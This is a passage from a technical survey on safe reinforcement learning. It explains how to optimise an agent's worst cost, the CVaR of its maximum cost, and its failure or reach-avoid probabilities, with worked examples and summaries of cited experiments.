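Suppose that costs are never negative, and let $m_t$ be the largest cost before step $t$, with $m_0 = 0$. After a step with cost $c_t$, the agent updates this number and pays the increase $d_t$:

$$m_{t+1} = \max\{m_t, c_t\}, \qquad d_t = m_{t+1} - m_t = \max\{0,\ c_t - m_t\}.$$

With costs of 1, 0, 4 and 2, the running maximum goes from 0 to 1, 1, 4 and 4. The agent pays 1, 0, 3 and 0, which adds up to 4, the largest cost. This works for every run, because all the intermediate values cancel:

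$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t = m_T - m_0 = \max_t c_t.$$

An agent that minimises its expected total payment therefore minimises the expected worst cost. The augmented state $(s,m)$ is enough to predict the next state, the next running maximum and the payment, so the usual Bellman equation holds exactly:

$$Q(s,m,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[d + \min_{a'} Q(s',m',a')\Big].$$

The min/max recursion fails because it compares the current cost with an average of later costs. An agent that remembers the worst cost so far only compares that number with the cost it has just observed, and the rest of the calculation is a sum.

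If costs can be negative, $m_0$ must be the lowest possible cost, and one adds it back to the total at the end. With margins, the agent remembers the smallest margin so far and receives the reward $\min\{0, g - m\}$. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* builds its constraint from the same increments.

In the two-option example, the agent first incurs a cost of 6 and then chooses between option A, with a cost of 12 or 0, and option B, with a cost of 9 or 7. Option A raises the worst cost so far by 6 or 0, an average of 3, and option B raises it by 3 or 1, an average of 2. The agent picks B, for an expected total of 6 + 2 = 8, which is the true expected worst cost.

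If the first cost had been 2, option A would add 10 or 0, an average of 5, and option B would add 7 or 5, an average of 6, so the agent would pick A. The Q-table has separate entries for the two histories, so an agent that arrives with 2 or 6 equally often gets an average of 7.5, which no memoryless rule can reach.

For endless runs, one can discount the payments by $\gamma$ as usual. The discounted total is exactly the expected worst cost of a run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, because the agent makes the payment at step $t$ only if the run lasts that long. This interpretation was only approximate for the safety Bellman equation. In the earlier example with margins of 0, 1 and then −1 permanently, the payments give the correct value of −0.81, whereas that equation gave −0.72. Discounting the payments still makes a distant failure count for little.

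### Which other scores can become a sum?

The same cancellation works for any score that depends on the rewards of a run, as Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) show in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent receives the change in the score:

$$r_t = F_{t+1} - F_t.$$

$F_t$ is the score of the first $t$ original rewards, and $F_0$ is 0. To compute the change in score, the agent adds a summary $h_t$ of past rewards to its state. For a maximum or minimum, the summary is one number. For an average, which Q-learning can't handle on the original states, it is the running total and the number of steps. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with their variability, requires three numbers. At worst, the summary is the whole list of past rewards, which grows with every step.

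Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected return in the new problem as in the original one. Any standard algorithm can therefore solve the new problem without changes, and its convergence guarantees carry over. In practice, the method is a layer of code between the environment and the algorithm.

Their smallest example has two steps, and the agent maximises the expected minimum of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent can then take a second reward of 0 or gamble on one that is 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the expected minimum is 0.7 if the agent gambles and 0 if it doesn't. After −1, it is −1.1 if the agent gambles and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that remembers the first reward gambles only after a 1 and averages −0.15. Always gambling averages −0.2, and never gambling averages −0.5.

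The larger experiments include Lunar Lander with random wind, where the agent receives a penalty proportional to its highest speed during the flight. The researchers trained this agent with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and compared it with one penalized for its squared speed at every step. Across different penalty weights, the first agent consistently found a better trade-off between landing well and keeping its top speed low. This is close to a safety problem, since a spacecraft can overheat if it goes too fast even briefly.

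They also tested small deterministic grids, where Cui and Yu's method of putting a minimum in the Bellman equation is valid without memory. On 30 random grids, the version with memory learned about as fast as the version without it and reached a slightly better average result. The extra input therefore doesn't seem to do much harm when it is unnecessary, at least on small problems.

Training on the exact score doesn't guarantee better results on new data. In a stock-trading test, agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio reached 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents trained on an approximation. In later test years, the two groups scored 0.51 and 0.53, a difference well within the variation between runs.

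### Discounting the maximum itself

Veviurko and colleagues keep the maximum in the Bellman equation and discount each reward before taking the maximum. They maximise the largest reward, but the method also works for minimising the largest cost. With nonnegative costs, the score of a run is then

$$\max\{c_0,\ \gamma c_1,\ \gamma^2 c_2, \dots\}.$$

Their auxiliary variable $y$ plays the part of the running maximum. It starts at 0, and after each step the agent updates it to

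$$y' = \frac{\max\{c,\, y\}}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ makes old costs larger instead of making future costs smaller, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 6 becomes a $y$ of 6.67 at the next step. A cost of 6.5 at that step doesn't set a new record, just as $0.9 \times 6.5 = 5.85$ is less than 6. The Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a,y) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{y',\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a',y')\big\}\Big].$$

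The equation needs the maximum with $y'$, even though the correct value can never be below $y'$, because without it a function that is 0 everywhere would also be a solution.

Veviurko and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, for a fixed policy and for the best one. The proof is like the one for the safety Bellman equation, but here the fixed point is also the right quantity. At $y = 0$, it equals the expected largest discounted cost from a given state, whether or not transitions are random.

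This form of discounting can leave an agent with no reason to avoid a more serious cost later. Suppose a robot gets a scratch, with a cost of 1, and could later crash, with a cost of 4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $y$ grows to 4.37 after 14 steps, so a crash at that point no longer changes the score. If the agent instead discounts each increase in the worst cost, the same crash still adds $0.9^{14} \times 3$, or about 0.69.

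The paper also extends the policy-gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ to improve its expected score $J$. The usual formula still holds if both the policy and the Q-values take $y$ as an input:

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s,y)\,\big].$$

The policy gradient is an average over the augmented states that the policy visits, with later states discounted. A step along it makes an action more likely in augmented states where that action has a high value. When the score is a cost, the agent steps in the opposite direction. A second theorem covers deterministic policies by following the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action. The first theorem lets the method work with PPO, and the second with TD3. Each network needs one extra input, and its output layer keeps the predicted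 value from falling below $y$.

The main experiments used the ball maze, with 1,000 steps per episode. The goal was either fixed or placed at random in one of two locations. Four of the six reward schemes gave rewards along the way, at every cell or at every second, third or fourth cell. The agents that maximised the largest reward learned to reach the goal with all four spacings. Ordinary PPO and TD3 tended to settle for an intermediate cell when the rewards were further apart.

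In a harder test, a robot arm with seven joints had to push or slide a puck to a target within 100 steps. TD3 trained to maximize the largest reward in an episode learned both tasks, but ordinary TD3 learned neither.

The comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the objective. The max-reward versions used higher discount factors (0.995 against 0.99 for TD3, and 0.999 against 0.99 for PPO), and max-reward PPO collected twice as many steps per update in the mazes. On the other hand, the researchers had tuned the maze rewards for the ordinary algorithms. More importantly for safety, these agents were trying to reach a high reward once, not to avoid ever incurring a high cost. Veviurko and colleagues suggest that memory helps because an agent that has already reached a good cell gives up nothing by leaving it. With costs, the same logic means that a robot that already has a scratch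 isn't penalized for getting another like it.

### Policies that circle forever

A robot that must reach a goal can exploit this indifference. Zhang and colleagues study the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent has to reach a target despite random transitions. They minimise the expected worst cost on the way, using the augmented state:

$$J(s,m) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\Big[J\big(s',\ \max\{m, c\}\big)\Big], \qquad J(s,m) = m \text{ at the target.}$$

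Suppose the robot has incurred a cost of 20. It can wait at a cost of 20 per step, or go through a doorway with a cost of 90 to reach the target. Waiting never raises its worst cost, so it may wait forever. The equation for this state is $J = \min\{J, 90\}$, which every number up to 90 satisfies. Zhang and colleagues state that repeated updates converge to a unique solution because the update is bounded and preserves order, but these properties don't rule out a loop like this one. With a sum of positive costs the problem doesn't arise, because a robot that never arrives accumulates an infinite total.

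They repair the method by adding a deadline. The state also includes the number of steps left, and a robot that hasn't reached the target when time runs out receives a very large cost. One can then work backwards from the deadline, and the solution is unique.

They tested this on a slippery grid with a deadline of 200 steps and a failure cost of one million. In the grid's interior, the robot moved as intended with probability 0.7 and slipped to each of the other three neighbouring cells with probability 0.1. Most cells had a cost of 20, but to cross the grid the robot had to pass through one of two gateways, with costs of 30 and 90. It took the gateway with a cost of 30 and reached the goal in 28 moves.

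The trajectory also shows that the objective doesn't discourage wandering. The robot entered the gateway five times, because visits after the first didn't raise the worst cost. In a second experiment, the planner found the actions that minimised the worst cost, then chose among them by total cost. The robot also had to visit certain cells in order and avoid another, and it completed this task using the same gateway. The paper gives one trajectory for each experiment. It doesn't report average costs over many runs or compare the planner with one that only minimises total cost.

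The failure cost also affects the choice of route. If missing the deadline costs a million, the robot would choose a gateway that costs 90 over one that costs 30 if that cut its chance of being late by more than about 0.006 percentage points. A smaller failure cost would give less weight to arriving on time, but if it were too small, not arriving could have a lower expected cost than arriving.

### Minimising the worst few percent of runs

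The expected worst cost still lets good runs offset bad ones. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad runs. At level $\alpha$, it is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, so at 5% it averages the worst one in twenty. For the largest cost $M$ of a run, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(M) = \min_z\Big\{z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{M - z,\, 0\}\big]\Big\}.$$

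The best threshold $z$ is the cost at which the worst share of runs begins. Take policy B from the first section, whose worst step has a cost of 1 in 90% of runs and 10 in the rest. At a level of 20%, half of the worst runs have a worst cost of 10 and half have 1, so their average is 5.5. With $z = 1$, the formula also gives $1 + (0.1 \times 9)/0.2 = 5.5$.

| Policy | CVaR at 100% | CVaR at 20% | CVaR at 5% |
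|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |
| B: 1 in 90% of runs, otherwise 10 | **1.9** | 5.5 | 10 |
| C: 0 in 95% of runs, otherwise 50 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the level falls it approaches the cost under the worst possible luck. If the CVaR at 5% is at most $b$, the worst cost exceeds $b$ in at most 5% of runs, which the same bound on the average wouldn't guarantee.

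Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, solve this problem exactly for runs of fixed length. They add only the running maximum to the state and work backwards to find, for each threshold $z$, the policy that minimises the expected excess $\max\{M - z, 0\}$. They then choose the threshold that gives the lowest total. Each threshold requires solving the whole problem again, but these solves can run in parallel, and one set of solutions serves every level $\alpha$.

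The excess over $z$ can also be written as a sum over steps, where each step contributes only the part of the running maximum's increase that lies above $z$. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, use this kind of sum for the CVaR of total cost, with a running total in place of the running maximum.

The agent has to keep the threshold it started with, because if it recalculated the worst 5% partway through a run, it might choose a different threshold and abandon its plan. Wei, Fauß and Chapman (2021), in *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting*, call the original plan a precommitment policy. They extend the method to endless runs with bounded costs, where the best policy for a given threshold no longer depends on time, so the agent can store one rule instead of one for every step.

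Chapman and colleagues applied the fixed-length method to a stormwater system with two tanks joined by a valve. Runoff enters at random, and if the water rises too high, it spills into a sewer that can overflow into a river or lake. The cost at each three-minute step was the height of the water above the spill level, up to two feet, and each run lasted one hour. The highest level matters more than the total because it determines the peak flow that pipes downstream must carry.

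They compared the original design with three modified versions and counted the starting water levels from which the CVaR could be kept to one foot or less. At a CVaR level of 5%, replacing the valve with a pump increased this count by 210%, enlarging the second tank by a fifth increased it by 71%, and adding a drain to the first tank increased it by 7%.

The calculation took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores for the four designs, although the system has only two state variables. The earlier *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) avoided adding the running maximum to the state. Chapman and colleagues compared their exact method with an approximation that also uses only the original states, replacing the maximum with a smooth function that can be handled as a sum. The approximation took about 10 minutes per design on a laptop and ranked the designs in the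 same order at the 5% level, but it estimated gains of 360% and 130% from the pump and the larger tank, respectively. They recommend using it to screen many designs before analysing the best few exactly.

### The price of the extra memory

The running maximum adds a dimension to the state space. On a grid with six variables and a hundred points for each, it raises the number of points from a trillion to a hundred trillion. If the costs take only a few values, the increase is much smaller. With costs of 0, 1 and 4, for example, the table is at most three times as large.

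Rounding every cost up to the next multiple of 0.1 raises the largest cost in a run by less than 0.1, however long the run is. The same rounding could raise the sum of costs over 1,000 steps by up to 100. For costs between 0 and 10, about a hundred levels are therefore enough to keep the error in the maximum below 0.1.

A larger table doesn't necessarily need more data. Chávez and Li bound the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal policy when a simulator can generate transitions from any state and action. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound grows with the numbers of original states and actions but not with the number of values the running total can take. The agent already knows how the total changes, so it only has to learn the original transitions. The same reasoning applies to a running maximum. The length of the runs and the CVaR level $\alpha$ matter more. Doubling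 the length multiplies the bound by 16, and the general bound for CVaR grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so it is 400 times higher at $\alpha = 5\%$ than for an average.

An agent that learns from its own runs has a harder time because it may rarely meet some combinations of state and running maximum. For example, a robot that seldom crashes has little experience of what to do after a crash. Q-learning can partly fix this by reusing its data. The running maximum doesn't affect what happens next in the environment, so one recorded step can train the entries for every value of $m$, with the reward recalculated for each. Veviurko and colleagues instead train on the value of $y$ that occurred. Reusing data across values of $m$ doesn't help with states the robot has never visited, and PPO can't do it because it needs data from its current policy.

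Long runs also provide little feedback, because the agent is penalised only when a step's cost exceeds the highest so far. If 1,000 costs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, only about 7.5 of them set a new high on average. Nägele and colleagues found that learning was slow at first in optimisation problems with many hundreds of steps, where the agent sought the best result at any point in a run. They suggest this was because the agent received no reward for almost the whole run, and propose starting with short runs and lengthening them during training.

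The method did well on shorter runs of this kind. In one task, an agent that simplified diagrams of quantum programs in 20 steps reached its best performance with about half as much training as an agent that maximised the sum. In another, agents built programs that prepare quantum states. On five problems, their average performance during training was between 3% and 62% higher than that of agents that maximised the sum. The two methods did about equally well on five related problems, in which agents searched for new error-correcting codes.

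Neural networks can therefore use the extra input on fairly complex tasks, although the exact guarantee again applies only when values are stored in a table. There is also less evidence for safety than for optimisation. Chapman et al. and Zhang et al. computed their policies from known models of small systems. The larger experiments measured the agents' performance but not how closely their learned values matched the true expected worst cost in a random environment.

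## Can an agent learn the probability of failure instead?

Suppose that each step has a cost of 1 if the agent is in the failure set and 0 if it isn't. The largest cost on a trajectory is then 1 if the trajectory contains a failure and 0 otherwise, so the expected worst cost is the probability of failure. The min/max recursion computes this probability exactly, even in a random environment, so the agent doesn't need to remember its worst step in this case. However, the agent no longer learns how serious a failure is, and a limit on the probability can permit more risk than it seems to.

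### Why yes-or-no costs are an exception

Let $c$ be the current cost and $C'$ the largest later cost. If both are 0 or 1, then

$$\max\{c,\, C'\} = c + (1-c)\,C'.$$

With $c = 1$, both sides are 1. With $c = 0$, both sides equal $C'$. For a given $c$, the right-hand side is a straight line in $C'$, so replacing $C'$ with its average gives the correct average of the maximum. If $\varphi(s)$ is the probability that a fixed policy fails at $s$ or later, then

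$$\varphi(s) = \max\big\{c(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\varphi(s')]\big\}.$$

In the earlier example with a tolerance of 10, option A had a cost of 12 or 0 and option B a cost of 9 or 7. With the recursion on margins, the agent chose A. The recursion on failures gives A a failure probability of 0.5 and B one of 0, so the agent chooses B. The result is the same if the random event lies many steps ahead, because a probability of 0.5 passes back unchanged through any number of safe steps. The gambler from the earlier discussion also does as well as the prophet here, because a gambler who sees a 1 knows that nothing larger can follow.

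The agent doesn't need to remember the running maximum, for a similar reason. The maximum stays at 0 until the first failure, and after that no action can change the score, so the agent can choose its actions from the current state alone.

The equation still has wrong solutions. A probability of 1 in every state satisfies it, even where failure is impossible. The correct solution is the smallest one, and repeated updates converge to it if they start from 0. After $n$ rounds, the estimate is the probability of failing within $n$ steps, including the current step.

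Control theorists worked this out before reinforcement learning took it up. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008) studied how to maximise the probability that a random system stays in an acceptable set $K$ for $N$ steps. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) writes their objective as an expected product of indicators, each of which is 1 if the state is in $K$ and 0 if it isn't:

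$$p_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{n=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}_K(s_n)\Big].$$

One failure makes the whole product 0, so the product is 1 minus the largest cost. Summers and Lygeros (2010) treated reach-avoid problems in the same framework. The probability of success is 1 in the target set and 0 in the failure set. In any other state, it is the average success probability over next states, under the action that makes this average highest. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) connects the two problems over a finite horizon and solves both with dynamic and linear programming.

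An agent that can't observe its state usually keeps a probability for each state it might be in. *Reachability for Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2014) points out that these probabilities are not enough here, because the objective is a product. The agent must also track how likely it is to have failed already.

### What a probability leaves out

A yes-or-no cost treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike, and it doesn't distinguish between passing a wall with a centimetre to spare and passing it with a metre. For a fixed policy, one can account for severity by learning the probability that the worst cost reaches each level. Suppose costs can be 0, 1 or 4, and a policy has a 30% chance of a cost of at least 1 and a 5% chance of a cost of 4. Its expected worst cost is $1 \times 0.3 + (4 - 1) \times 0.05 = 0.45$. This method evaluates a policy but doesn't find the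 best one, because the policy that best avoids scratches may not be the one that best avoids crashes, and the best compromise can again depend on the worst cost so far.

A yes-or-no cost also gives the agent no warning before a failure, because it stays at 0 until the robot hits the wall. A margin shrinks as the robot drifts towards the wall, so the robot can learn from near misses. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, the agent needs about 10,000 runs to see one failure. When failure is certain, every action has a failure probability of 1, so the agent has no reason to choose a mild failure over a severe one.

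### Estimating risk during training

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with these gaps by using the failure probability only to decide what the agent should optimise. Their method, RESPO, learns three quantities: the ordinary return $V$, the discounted total cost of violations $V_c$, and the failure probability $\varphi^*$ of the safest policy. The objective is

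$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(1-\varphi^*(s)\big)\,V(s) - \varphi^*(s)\,V_c(s)\Big].$$

Where the agent can avoid failure for certain, it maximises reward subject to $V_c = 0$, which rules out every violation. Where failure is certain, it minimises the total violation, which depends on both the size and the number of violations. In between, $\varphi^*$ determines how much weight the agent gives to reward and how much to reducing violations.

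Ganai and colleagues use the total because the worst violation gives a weak training signal. If an agent reduces a violation that isn't the worst on its trajectory, the worst violation doesn't change. Penalizing only the worst violation also lets the agent add smaller ones and doesn't require it to return to safety after a failure. Ganai and colleagues prove that in deterministic environments, an agent trained on their objective returns to safety if it can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

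To make the updates a contraction, the training rule multiplies the next estimate by $\gamma$:

$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\{c(s),\ \gamma\,p(s')\}.$$

Here the result is exactly the probability of failing before a random ending. It is never higher than the true probability of failure. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that is certain to lead to failure in 100 steps gets a value of 0.37, so the agent still gives reward a weight of 0.63 there.

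The constraint also works poorly in random environments. If every state carries some unavoidable risk, no policy can bring $V_c$ to zero. The multiplier on violations then rises until it reaches the algorithm's cap, which in effect becomes a fixed penalty weight on violations. Ganai and colleagues prove that training converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems if the critics learn fastest, followed in order by the policy, the failure estimate and the multiplier.

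The experiments compared RESPO with seven other safe methods and one unconstrained method on six simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables. On the half-cheetah, RESPO earned the highest reward of the safe methods with no violations. On a task in which a robot must press certain buttons and avoid obstacles that move, an earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times the violations.

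Removing parts of the method made it worse. When it kept the failure estimate but used the worst violation instead of the total, costs were very high. Ordinary constrained training with a budget of zero kept violations low but earned almost no reward. These experiments measured rewards and costs, so they are better evidence for combining the objectives than for the accuracy of the learned probabilities.

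### A lower bound on the chance of success

RESPO has no explicit target to reach. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must have at least probability $p$ of reaching a target without failing, while keeping its total cost as low as possible. For example, a warehouse vehicle might have to reach a loading dock without hitting anyone, using as little battery as possible.

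One could learn the success probability from a reward of 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, but then the agent gets no feedback until it first arrives. Pan and colleagues instead use the reach-avoid equation with a discount and an average over next states. In the sign convention used here, it is

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max\big\{l(s),\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big\}\Big\}.$$

The safety margin $g$ is $-M$ in the failure set and $M$ elsewhere, for some positive number $M$. The target margin $l$ is $M$ in the target and negative elsewhere. Designers can shape $l$ outside the target, for example by making it less negative as the agent gets closer, which gives the agent feedback before it arrives. The update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$. The main theorem is that wherever $V(s)$ is positive,

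$$\Pr(\text{success from } s) \ge \frac{V(s)}{M}.$$

To see why, let $U(s)$ be $V(s)/M$ where $V$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Then $U$ is 1 in the target and 0 in the failure set. At any other state with a positive value, the negative $l(s)$ can't be the larger term, so $V(s)$ is at most $\gamma$ times the average next value. It follows that $U(s) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s')]$ at every state outside the two sets. Applying this inequality again at each step until the run succeeds or fails gives

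$$U(s) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}\big] \le \Pr(\text{success}),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps to the target. Pan and colleagues obtain the theorem from similar conditions that Bai Xue, one of the co-authors, had established in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024).

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the agent is certain to succeed, but only after 200 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is $0.99^{200}M$, so the theorem only certifies a success probability of at least 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every state more than 68 steps from the target, however safe the route. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the certified probability to 0.82 but slows convergence.

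Failures also loosen the bound, because they count as $-M$ rather than 0. If the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and to a failure otherwise, the average is $0.9M - 0.1M = 0.8M$. The certified probability is then $0.8\gamma$, or 0.79, although the true probability is 0.9. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the bound is 0 and gives no guarantee.

A low value therefore doesn't show that success is unlikely, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) studies conditions that hold exactly when the success probability meets a threshold, but they are meant for verifying a given system, not for training an agent.

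### Correcting for the discount

To offset the discount, Pan and colleagues divide by a compensation factor, the average discount over successful runs:

$$\kappa(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}\big], \qquad \hat p(s) = \frac{V(s)}{M\,\kappa(s)}.$$

In the 200-step example, $\kappa$ is 0.13 and the corrected estimate is 1, which is the true value. In the one-step example, the estimate rises only from 0.79 to 0.8, because the correction removes the effect of the discount but not the penalty for failures.

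Pan and colleagues treat $\hat p$ as a training aid, not a certified bound. With exact values of $V$ and $\kappa$, it would still be a lower bound on the success probability, because $V(s)/M$ is at most $\kappa(s)$ times that probability, by the first inequality in the proof. In practice, a network estimates $\kappa$ from the current policy's successful runs, and an estimate that is too low makes the agent look safer than it is. For example, if $V/M$ is 0.08 and the true $\kappa$ is 0.134, $\hat p$ should be 0.60, but estimating $\kappa$ at 0.10 raises it to 0.80. Small errors in $\kappa$ matter most on long routes, where $\kappa$ is close to zero.

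The resulting algorithm, RAPCPO, adjusts the policy to raise the chance of success in states where $\hat p$ is below the threshold. In the other states, it also tries to lower the cost. If the adjustments for these two goals conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. The policy converges to a local optimum of this substitute problem, but its true success probability may still be below $p$.

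### Results in simulation

Pan and colleagues set the threshold to 0.5 and tested the method in three deterministic tasks and two random ones. In the random tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper and the half-cheetah had to reach a target while 10% noise disturbed their actions. RAPCPO had lower costs and higher success rates than the other methods in both. The comparison isn't entirely even, because most of the other methods solve a different problem, in which total cost must stay within a budget that the researchers set from RAPCPO's results.

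RC-PPO, a 2024 method by So, Ge and Fan, addresses the same problem for deterministic environments. On two deterministic tasks, with equal training, RC-PPO reached the target in 62% and 74% of runs, and RAPCPO reached it in 78% and 89%.

Another experiment isolated the effect of the shaped margins. Both versions used the compensation factor and had the same amount of training.

| Task | Success rate with a signal only at the target | Success rate with shaped margins |
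|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (random) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopper (random) | 32% | 94% |
| Point robot (deterministic) | 45% | 78% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft (deterministic) | 47% | 88% |

Shaping therefore made a large practical difference, even though it can't make the certified bound tighter than the simpler equation's. The researchers also compared estimates with true probabilities on FrozenLake, a small grid with slippery ice, and found that the compensation factor made the simpler equation's estimates noticeably more accurate.

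With a threshold of $p = 0$, the hopper barely moved, which kept its cost low. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while thresholds from 0.8 to 1 raised the cost sharply for little extra success. In this range, $p$ acted more as a tuning parameter than as a guarantee of the final success rate.

### Computing the probability without a discount

A task with a deadline doesn't need a discount. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) adds the remaining time to the state and freezes the system once it enters the target or the failure set. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the deadline if it is in the target and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is exactly the success probability. Standard algorithms can learn this probability with $\gamma = 1$, so a successful run of 200 steps still counts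 as 1.

The method is designed for systems that move in continuous time under random disturbances. As the time step shrinks, the success probability approaches the solution of a partial differential equation, at least for a slightly smoothed target. Hoshino and Nakahira first use TD3 to train a critic on simulated runs, then gradually add a penalty for violating the equation and its boundary conditions. The penalty requires a model of the dynamics.

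They tested the order of training on a point that moves along a line with random noise and must reach position 2 within two seconds. Training on the equation alone failed in six of ten attempts. The failed networks came close to satisfying the equation, but their values were nearly trivial and their policies were poor. TD3 alone found a good policy every time but estimated the probabilities less accurately. The combined method found a good policy in all ten attempts and was about as accurate as the successful attempts with the equation alone.

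The harder test was a drifting car described by eight variables, including the time left. The researchers compared the learned probabilities with success rates in simulation. The mean squared error fell from 0.066 for standard TD3 to 0.059 for the combined method. The combined method's typical error was therefore about 0.24, so a state with an estimate of 0.9 could easily have a success rate of only two in three. The combined method was more accurate than TD3 far from the states that TD3 usually visited, but less accurate close to them.

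### When a limit on risk calls for memory

An agent needs no memory to minimise the probability of failure, but it may need memory to maximise the probability of success while keeping the probability of failure within a limit. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-state example. The agent can wait safely or make an attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 9%, fails with probability 1% and otherwise leaves the agent where it was.

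A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. If it ever makes an attempt, it keeps making attempts until one succeeds or fails, so its failure probability is 10%, however rarely it tries. Under a limit of 9%, the only permitted stationary policy waits forever and never succeeds.

Omidi and colleagues instead use a lottery, which the agent draws once at the start. With probability 0.9 it makes attempts until one is decisive, and otherwise it waits forever. This policy fails in 9% of runs and succeeds in 81%. An agent that counts its attempts and gives up after 21 does nearly as well, failing in 8.9% of runs and succeeding in 80%. Omidi and colleagues can bring the gap between the best policy and the best stationary one as close to 1 as they like by changing the numbers.

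Their algorithm finds the best policy by linear programming. This policy consists of two stationary policies and one random switch between them, so the agent needs to remember only whether it has switched. They tested the algorithm on a ship that must reach a port in random wind without hitting an island or the riverbanks. The ship can also anchor permanently in shallow water.

| Required chance of never failing | Reaches the port | Anchors permanently | Fails |
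|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| 85% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 65% | 67% | 0% | 33% |

The benefit over a stationary policy was much smaller than in the three-state example. The switch raised the chance of reaching the port by at most 16%, from 0.138 to 0.160, and made no difference at some limits. The stationary policy used for comparison was built from the same solution and isn't necessarily the best stationary policy.

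### What a threshold permits

The lottery meets the 9% limit only on average, because some agents draw "wait". An agent that draws "attempt" still fails with probability 10%, so a passenger who learned that their agent had drawn "attempt" might reasonably object.

An optimiser also tends to use all the risk it is allowed. The ship could have stayed safer by anchoring more often, but at the 95% and 85% levels its failure probability was exactly the maximum allowed. If failure is catastrophic, a designer should therefore ask how much of the permitted risk is unavoidable. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) first computes the safest policy, to check that a threshold is achievable, and then minimises cost. If the safest policy fails in 0.1% of runs, a 5% limit lets the agent take up to fifty times the unavoidable risk to save money or time.

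Small risks also add up with use. With a failure probability of 1% per delivery, a thousand independent deliveries lead to ten failures on average, and the chance of no failures is about 1 in 23,000. With a failure probability of one in a million per decision, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would have a 16% chance of failing within an hour and a 99% chance of failing within a day.

Over an unlimited horizon, any constant risk per step makes failure certain. Every policy then has a failure probability of 1, so a careful agent and a reckless one score the same under the objective. In a model with finitely many states, the chance of staying safe forever is positive only if the agent can reach a place where it can remain with no risk. For the ship, these places are the port and the anchorage, and the threshold limits the risk of failure on the way there.

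Whether such a place exists can depend on how the designer models noise. Omidi and colleagues also tested a pendulum that must stay nearly upright, and found states from which it could stay that way forever with probability one. They had limited the random disturbance to a maximum size. With an unbounded normal distribution, a large enough push would be possible at every step, so no state would be safe forever. They also estimated each action's results from 100 random samples, so an outcome with a probability of 1% had a 37% chance of being left out of the model.

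Testing can't easily show that a policy's probability of failure is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For one in a million, the engineer needs about three million. If even that risk is unacceptable, the engineer has to rule out failure under every disturbance that can occur, which requires knowing a bound on the disturbances, but not their probabilities.

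## What if chance is treated as an opponent?

Suppose an opponent, instead of chance, picks the next state from all possible ones. The min/max recursion is then exact again, and the agent needs no memory of earlier costs. However, an outcome with a one-in-a-billion probability now counts as much as a likely one. Control engineers therefore limit the opponent to disturbances within a fixed range, and some recent methods train a neural network to play the opponent.

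### Why the recursion becomes exact

For a fixed policy, replace the average over next states with the worst of them:

$$W(s) = \max\Big\{c(s),\ \max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s)>0} W(s')\Big\}.$$

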